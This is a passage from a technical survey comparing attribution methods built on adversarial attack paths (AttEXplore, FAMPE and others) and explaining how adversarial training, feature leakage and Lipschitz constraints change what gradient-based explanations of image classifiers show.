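These results don't show that leaving the data distribution caused the earlier methods' problems, because Zhu, Jin and colleagues count an input as out of distribution if the model no longer gives it the original label. By that definition, if the original shows a cat, an ordinary photograph of a dog is out of distribution, and meaningless noise that the network still labels a cat is in distribution. Their midpoint, (3, 4, 3, 5), is the original at half the brightness, and a network may well label it correctly.

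By this definition, MFABA barely leaves the distribution. It stops at the first input with a new label, so only the last gradient is taken outside the distribution, and the trapezoid rule gives that gradient half weight. The objection applies better to AGI, which continues until the network predicts one particular class and may pass through several others on the way.

The insertion test has the same problem as the paths. It starts from a blank image, so its early stages show the network photographs with most of their pixels missing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues discount deletion scores partly because the scores come from images that have lost their important features, but the early insertion images are equally unnatural.

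Part of LA's success also has a simpler explanation. Because εᵢ is proportional to xᵢ, the score is proportional to xᵢ·|gᵢ|, averaged over nearby inputs. LA is therefore close to gradient times input, which gives the best possible ranking in a linear model when removed features are set to zero. When the researchers gave every pixel the same εᵢ instead, insertion and deletion scores worsened on every network they tested. They take this to mean that brighter pixels need a larger neighbourhood. It may also mean that scaling by the pixel's value suits a test that replaces pixels with black.

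Staying close to the input also has a drawback. LA measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes, so in the saturated model it would again give x₁ no credit. IG's straight line from zero passes through unrealistic inputs, but it also reaches the region where x₁ matters.

### AttEXplore and its successors

Another branch of the family kept the longer paths and changed how the gradients are computed. AttEXplore, which most of the MFABA researchers presented at a conference in 2024, is based on the idea that a perturbation which also fools other networks is more likely to involve features that matter in general. It borrows an attack designed for this purpose. At every step it creates several randomly altered copies of the image, averages their gradients and takes a sign step in the average direction. If ḡ is the average gradient, feature i's credit for the step is

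η·sign(ḡᵢ) · ḡᵢ = η|ḡᵢ|

An AttEXplore map is thus a sum of saliency maps taken at successive points on the path, each averaged over noisy copies. No score can be negative, so the map can't distinguish pixels that support the label from pixels that count against it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, tried ten other attacks in the same framework. They reported that the best version, AttEXplore++, improved on AttEXplore by an average of 7.57% across five networks and on other methods by 32.62%.

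AttEXplore alters its copies by multiplying the image's frequency spectrum by random noise. Low frequencies carry the image's broad shapes, and high frequencies carry its edges and textures. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) suspected that treating all frequencies alike was a mistake, since networks rely on them to different degrees. Their method, FAMPE, splits each image's spectrum at the point below which 90% of its energy lies, perturbs the two parts separately, and weights the low frequencies by α and the high frequencies by 1 − α. It otherwise takes steps and assigns credit as AttEXplore does. FAMPE first appeared in October 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

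They tested both methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten steps and 20 altered copies per step. The insertion scores were:

| | Best α | AttEXplore | FAMPE, one α per network | FAMPE, α chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.554 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.358 | 0.405 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.291 | 0.334 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.442 | 0.476 |
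| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 0.530 |

With one α per network, FAMPE was significantly better than AttEXplore on four of the five networks, by 3.7% to 15.4%, and tied on Inception-v3. When Yavari and colleagues turned the frequency split off, the results matched AttEXplore's to within 0.003, so other differences between the two programs can't explain the gains. They chose the best α using the same photographs they report results for, which slightly favours FAMPE, but the neighbouring values of α also beat AttEXplore on those four networks.

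MaxViT-T and Inception-v3 did best with an α that puts more weight on edges and textures, and the other models with one that puts more weight on broad shapes. The best α therefore doesn't depend simply on whether a model is a transformer or an older design. Changing α rescales both the image and the noise, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't separate the two effects.

Choosing α for each image raised the insertion scores further. But the procedure tries 11 values and keeps the one that scores highest on a short version of the insertion test, which almost guarantees a higher score on the full test. Yavari and colleagues recognised this and checked whether the highest-scored pixel lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On MaxViT-T, the share of images that passed rose from 64.4% with AttEXplore to 72.5%. On Inception-v3 it fell from 89.4% to 87.1%, although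 the insertion score had improved. They recommend using one α per network by default, and using an independent measure to validate any method tuned on insertion scores. They also state that scores which add up to the change in loss do not establish sensitivity, contrary to the argument in the MFABA paper.

Their experiments provide one of the few comparisons of AGI and AttEXplore by a group that developed neither. The order often differs from the one Zhu, Jin and colleagues found:

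| Insertion score, AGI / AttEXplore | Zhu, Jin and colleagues | Yavari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.404 / 0.443 | 0.384 / 0.532 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.415 / 0.324 | 0.310 / 0.345 |
| VGG16 | 0.329 / 0.299 | 0.249 / 0.280 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.521 / 0.407 | 0.293 / 0.383 |

AGI scores best on three of the four networks in the first column and on none in the second. Yavari and colleagues point out that absolute scores depend on the sample of images, the fill-in, the preprocessing and the number of pixels replaced at a time, none of which researchers have standardised. Differences in how each group implemented the attacks may also affect the scores. A gain of a few percent in one group's table is therefore weak evidence that one attack path explains a network better than another.

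## How training changes what the direction shows

AttEXplore and related methods change the attack to better explain a network, but the network itself may be hard to explain. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, reports that heatmaps were enough to find biases in simple cases but helped real users little in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons, that networks reason too differently from people or that heatmaps reveal too little.

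The same question arises for the four-feature model. The sign step moves feature 3 (weight −0.01) as far as feature 1 (weight 2). The problem could be that the sign operation hides this difference, or that the model uses feature 3 at all. Adversarial training tends to remove weights like feature 3's.

### Why weak weights shrink

A linear classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of w·x. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is G(−y(w·x)), where G never decreases, so increasing the margin never increases the loss.

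Adversarial training replaces each example with its worst-case version before the model learns from it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation is −yε·sign(w), which lowers the margin by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used this to work out what happens to each weight. The loss becomes G(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x)), and one step of gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to

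G′ · ( y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ) )

where G′ is the slope of the loss. The first term pulls the weight towards the feature's association with the label, as in ordinary training. The second pulls it towards zero, with the same strength for every feature.

Suppose each feature is centred so that its two class averages are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. The average of y·xᵢ is then the feature's strength, aᵢ. With ε = 0.1, the pull towards zero is weaker than a strength of 0.5 but stronger than one of 0.05.

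Chalasani and colleagues proved a version of this for a group of features S. It requires a convex loss, and the group must be independent of the other features once the label is known. The average growth of the group's weights in one step is then at most

Ḡ′ · (a_S − ε), where a_S = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ|wᵢ|

and Ḡ′ is the average slope. If a_S is below ε, the weights shrink overall. The theorem covers a single training step and doesn't describe the finished model.

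The independence condition matters in the earlier two-feature example, where x₁ was the label plus noise and x₂ was the same noise. The strength of x₂ is zero, but x₂ can't form a group alone because it shares its noise with x₁. For both features together, with weights (1, −1), a_S is ½, so the theorem guarantees shrinkage only if ε exceeds ½. When ε is below ½, the model still classifies every attacked example correctly. An adversarially trained model can therefore keep using a feature that has no information about the label.

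The comparison between aᵢ and ε also depends on units, so recording a length in centimetres instead of metres could stop its weight from shrinking.

Shrinking a weight doesn't change the sign step unless the weight reaches exactly zero. If feature 3's weight went from −0.01 to −0.0001, the step would still move the feature by ε. If the weight became zero, the attack would be (−ε, −ε, 0, 0), and features 1 and 2 would still tie. Plain gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, because the term −ε·sign(wᵢ) is zero there and the next example pushes the weight away.

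### Sparser attributions

Integrated gradients change more gradually as weights shrink. Chalasani and colleagues showed that in a one-layer model, feature i gets a share of the output change proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline, so a feature with a small weight gets a small share.

To measure how concentrated the attributions were, they used the Gini index of the absolute scores. It is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if a few features have nearly all the attribution. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus an ℓ1 penalty, a standard way to encourage small weights. Each cell below gives the rise in the Gini index of integrated gradients, then the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

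| | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 / 0.8 | 0.004 / 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 / 4.7 | 0.008 / 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 / 0.57 | 0.022 / 1.51 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 / 2.5 | 0.06 / 2.6 |
| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 / 0.9 | 0.15 / 0.1 |

The ℓ1 penalty did about as well as adversarial training on the tabular models, which were logistic regressions, to which the theorem applies. On the image models, which were deep networks, adversarial training had a much larger effect than the penalty. Chalasani and colleagues concluded that sparse attributions in deep networks don't necessarily come from sparse weights.

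A map with one random bright pixel would have a Gini index close to 1, so a high index doesn't mean an attribution is correct. In the four-feature model, setting feature 3's weight to zero leaves the gradient's index at about 0.65 but doubles the sign vector's index from 0.25 to 0.5.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable explanations. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute integrated-gradients scores for the change in loss between x and any input within the budget. The sign step raises the loss through every feature it moves, so its scores are all positive and add up to the rise in loss.

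### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones. Their test, DiffROAR, adapts ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by |gᵢ|.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
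3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the bottom-pixel network from that of the top-pixel network.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, SVHN (house numbers) | positive | positive, 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
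| Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | about the same as random | positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | negative below k = 40% | positive |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 (ten groups of classes) | negative below k = 40% | positive |

Adversarial training with larger budgets raised the scores further. Three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points at k = 20% after ordinary training, and about 15 each after ℓ∞ adversarial training with a budget of 6/255.

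The loss gradient, which attackers use, gave the same pattern as the logit gradient. But the sign step should still score about zero however the network was trained, because almost all its pixels tie in the ranking. The paper contradicts itself about another ranking, sign(xᵢ)·gᵢ, which keeps the gradient's sign. The introduction to its appendix says this ranking fails for both kinds of network, but the detailed results report positive scores for adversarially trained ones.

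Like ROAR, DiffROAR relies on retraining, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the new network learns the same features as the original. They therefore also built a dataset in which they knew where the relevant information was.

### Feature leakage

Each image in this dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern, a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

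Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on BlockMNIST, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions. After ordinary training, their gradients still highlighted both that block and the digit, but after ℓ2 adversarial training the gradients highlighted only the digit. Wang, Lin and colleagues similarly found that attack components lay on the object more often in adversarially trained networks.

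Shah and colleagues explain this by "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. To test this, they made a version of BlockMNIST with the digit always at the top. Ordinary networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted only the digit. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods also showed leakage on the original BlockMNIST but not on the fixed-position version.

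The leaking gradient still describes the network's sensitivity correctly, because the output could well change if part of a digit appeared in the uninformative block. Shah and colleagues agree that such counterfactual changes seem natural in hindsight, but they point out that a user would take the heatmap to mean that the pattern mattered to this prediction.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has d blocks, and the signal is always in one of the first d/2. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and little noise in the data, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same size on all of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. If training such a network converges, it produces a maximum-margin classifier. The gradient therefore identifies the blocks that can contain the signal, but not which of them contains it in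 a given input.

A small example shows how robustness can remove the leakage. Suppose one of five features equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other four are zero. The model f = x₁ + … + x₅ is always right. At the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the gradient of f is 1 for all five features. A sign step with ε = 0.35 changes the input to (0.65, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35) and lowers f from 1 to −0.75, which flips the prediction.

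Now suppose the model ignores any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and moves every other value 0.35 closer to zero before adding them up. A small ReLU network can do this. The same attack now leaves a score of 0.3, so the prediction doesn't change. At the original input, the gradient is 1 for the first feature and exactly 0 for the others, so both the gradient and the sign step identify the correct feature.

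Shah and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind, with ten features, five of which could contain the signal. In ordinary networks, the gradients were equal for all five. In networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.35, the gradients clearly highlighted the feature that contained the signal. Both kinds of network classified every test example correctly, so poor accuracy didn't cause the leakage.

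### Gradients and the nearest boundary

Another explanation for why adversarial training helps involves the decision boundary. In a linear two-class model, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere, so it points along the shortest ℓ2 route to the other class. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, so the gradient at an image may not point along the shortest route if the nearest boundary lies in another region with a different gradient.

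Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, who also proposed BIG, bound the difference between the two directions. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the normal vector there. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, then

‖n − g(x)‖₂ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖₂

The bound follows almost directly from the assumption, since a gradient that changes slowly can't be very different at the boundary. The researchers make the connection to adversarial training by citing earlier work that links robust predictions to stable gradients. With more than two classes, the boundary's normal also depends on the rival class's gradient, but they used only the predicted class's gradient.

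They measured the ℓ2 distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point their attacks could find. On ImageNet, the distance was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.41 after ℓ2 training with a budget of 3, and 2.25 and 1.61 after ℓ∞ training with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.96 to 1.23 after ℓ2 training.

These distances may exaggerate the improvement in direction. Some of them exceed 2, the maximum distance between unit vectors, so the researchers weren't comparing unit vectors, and shorter gradients tend to be closer together even at the same angle. Adversarial training shortens gradients considerably. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) found in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* that it reduced their ℓ1 norm to about 2% of its original value on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.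 Measuring angles would have separated the change in direction from the change in length.

The comparison within a single network is less vulnerable to this problem. On two measures, across images, the ordinary ResNet-50's gradients tended to overlap more with the box people had drawn around the object when they were closer to their boundary counterparts (correlations of 0.40 and 0.46). On two other measures, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.07. In any case, overlap with a box measures how well a gradient matches where people expect the evidence to be.

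### Networks trained with an optimal-transport loss

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied networks that build robustness into the design. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖₂

If f(x) = 2 and the prediction changes at 0, no attack with an ℓ2 size below 2 can succeed. The researchers enforced the limit on every layer and trained the networks to minimise

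E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ · E[max(0, m − y·f(x))]

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the positive and negative class. The first two terms push the classes' scores as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. The third penalises examples whose margin is below m.

This problem has an equivalent form in terms of optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The solution is a transport plan, which pairs inputs from one class with inputs from the other. For a pair x and z, the optimal f satisfies

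f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖₂

The score therefore falls at the maximum permitted rate along the whole line from x to z. This requires the gradient to have length 1 and lie along this line, so moving against the gradient from x leads to x's partner.

It also leads to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose x = (3, 1) has a score of 2, and its partner z = (0, −3) has a score of −3. They are 5 apart, and the gradient at x is (0.6, 0.8). The score falls by 1 per unit of distance, so it reaches 0 after a distance of 2, at (1.8, −0.6). No closer point can have a score of 0, because the Lipschitz limit rules it out. In general, the nearest boundary point is

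x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

Serrurier and colleagues call this an FGSM attack, but it uses the whole gradient, not only its sign. A sign step from (3, 1) would change both features equally and move off the line to z.

The result about the transport direction requires f to be the exact optimum. The result about the nearest boundary point also requires a gap between the two classes, with m less than twice its width. Under these conditions, the classifier makes no mistakes. But the trained networks were 96% accurate at telling cats from dogs and 67% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 98% and 75% for unconstrained networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee where their gradients point. The transport plan also minimises the total pixel-by-pixel distance between paired pictures, so a picture's partner may not show the change a person would consider most natural.

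To test the gradients as attributions, the researchers replaced groups of pixels and correlated each group's total score with the fall in the network's output. Higher correlations are better. Each cell gives the result for the optimal-transport network, then for the unconstrained one:

| | Gradient size, pixels replaced with noise | Gradient size, pixels set to zero | Integrated gradients, pixels set to zero |
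|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.543 / 0.134 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.400 / 0.125 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.037 / 0.027 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.057 / 0.023 |

The gradient did better on the optimal-transport networks in every case, though only slightly for cats and dogs with noise. But on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, integrated gradients predicted the effect of setting pixels to zero better than the gradient did. So even on these networks, the output's sensitivity to a pixel differed from the pixel's contribution relative to a zero baseline.

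The gradients also matched the image regions people had marked as important better than the gradients of over 100 other networks did. Following the gradient past the boundary produced recognisable changes, such as a 0 turning into a 5. The changes were less clear on ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of defining transport between 1,000 classes.

### Relying on very few pixels

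Chalasani and colleagues considered concentrated attributions an advantage, but later work found a danger in them. Duan and colleagues called the concentration produced by ℓ∞ adversarial training the "inequality phenomenon". Chen and colleagues describe and extend their experiments. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gradients had a Gini index of 0.544 after ordinary training and 0.933 after adversarial training.

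When Chen and colleagues added strong random noise to the pixels with the highest attributions, the adversarially trained network's error rate reached about 70%. It did worse than the ordinary network even when they added the noise to randomly chosen pixels.

Training a model against small changes to every pixel doesn't protect it against a large change to one pixel. For example, linear models with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) have the same ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers both margins by ε. But changing a single feature by 1 can move the first model's score by 1, and the second's by only ¼.

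The attribution is faithful here, because the network did depend on the pixels it marked. The noise test is evidence that a sparse explanation can be faithful to a fragile model. But a concentrated attribution doesn't always mean the network is fragile. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the index from 0.530 to 0.666, yet the network tolerated the noise better than an ordinary one did.

Chen and colleagues reduced the concentration by rewarding the network during adversarial training for gradients that pointed in the same direction as an ordinary network's. In their strongest version, the Gini index fell from 0.933 to 0.694. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 70.7% to 72.2%, and accuracy under attack fell from 33.3% to 31.2%. Networks with similar accuracy and robustness can therefore have quite different gradients.

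### Gradients that look meaningful

Researchers call gradients "perceptually aligned" if they resemble something a person would recognise, as those of robust networks often do. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed that this resemblance can be misleading. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit of any classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it also adds ∇c(x) to every logit's gradient. With a suitable c, the gradients could form a picture of a cat without any change in the classifier's predictions.

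The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding c(x) changes neither its gradient nor the gradient-sign step. Reading an attack direction as an attribution therefore avoids this particular problem. Reassuringly, Shah and colleagues found the same pattern for loss gradients as for logit gradients.

Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju later explained the resemblance by "off-manifold robustness". Realistic photographs occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. If a network's output hardly changes when an image moves out of this region, the gradient has almost no component in the directions that lead out of it. The gradient therefore resembles a change from one realistic photograph to another. This would also be true of a network that recognised waterbirds by the water, so a natural-looking gradient does not prove that the network uses the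 right evidence.

### Explaining a different model

Someone who needs to explain an existing model can't retrain it and explain the new one instead. Suppose a model has 1,000 weak features, each with strength 0.1, and one strong feature with strength 1, all with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best linear classifier weights each feature in proportion to its strength and is right more than 99.9% of the time. The weak features together supply about 91% of its average margin.

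Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 shrinks the weak weights towards zero and leaves the strong feature. The new model uses that feature alone and is right about 84% of the time. Its explanation is short and easy to follow, but it attributes nearly all of the model's output to a feature that supplied only 9% of the original model's margin.

Changing the training also changes the answers real networks give. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.3% after ordinary training and 70.7% after adversarial training, so the two networks disagreed on at least 16.6% of the images. The optimal-transport network for CelebA detected 86% of moustaches, compared with 47% for the unconstrained network, but it also detected a moustache on 24% of the faces without one, compared with 1%. The better attributions in Serrurier and colleagues' moustache test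 therefore come from a network that makes quite different decisions from the unconstrained one.
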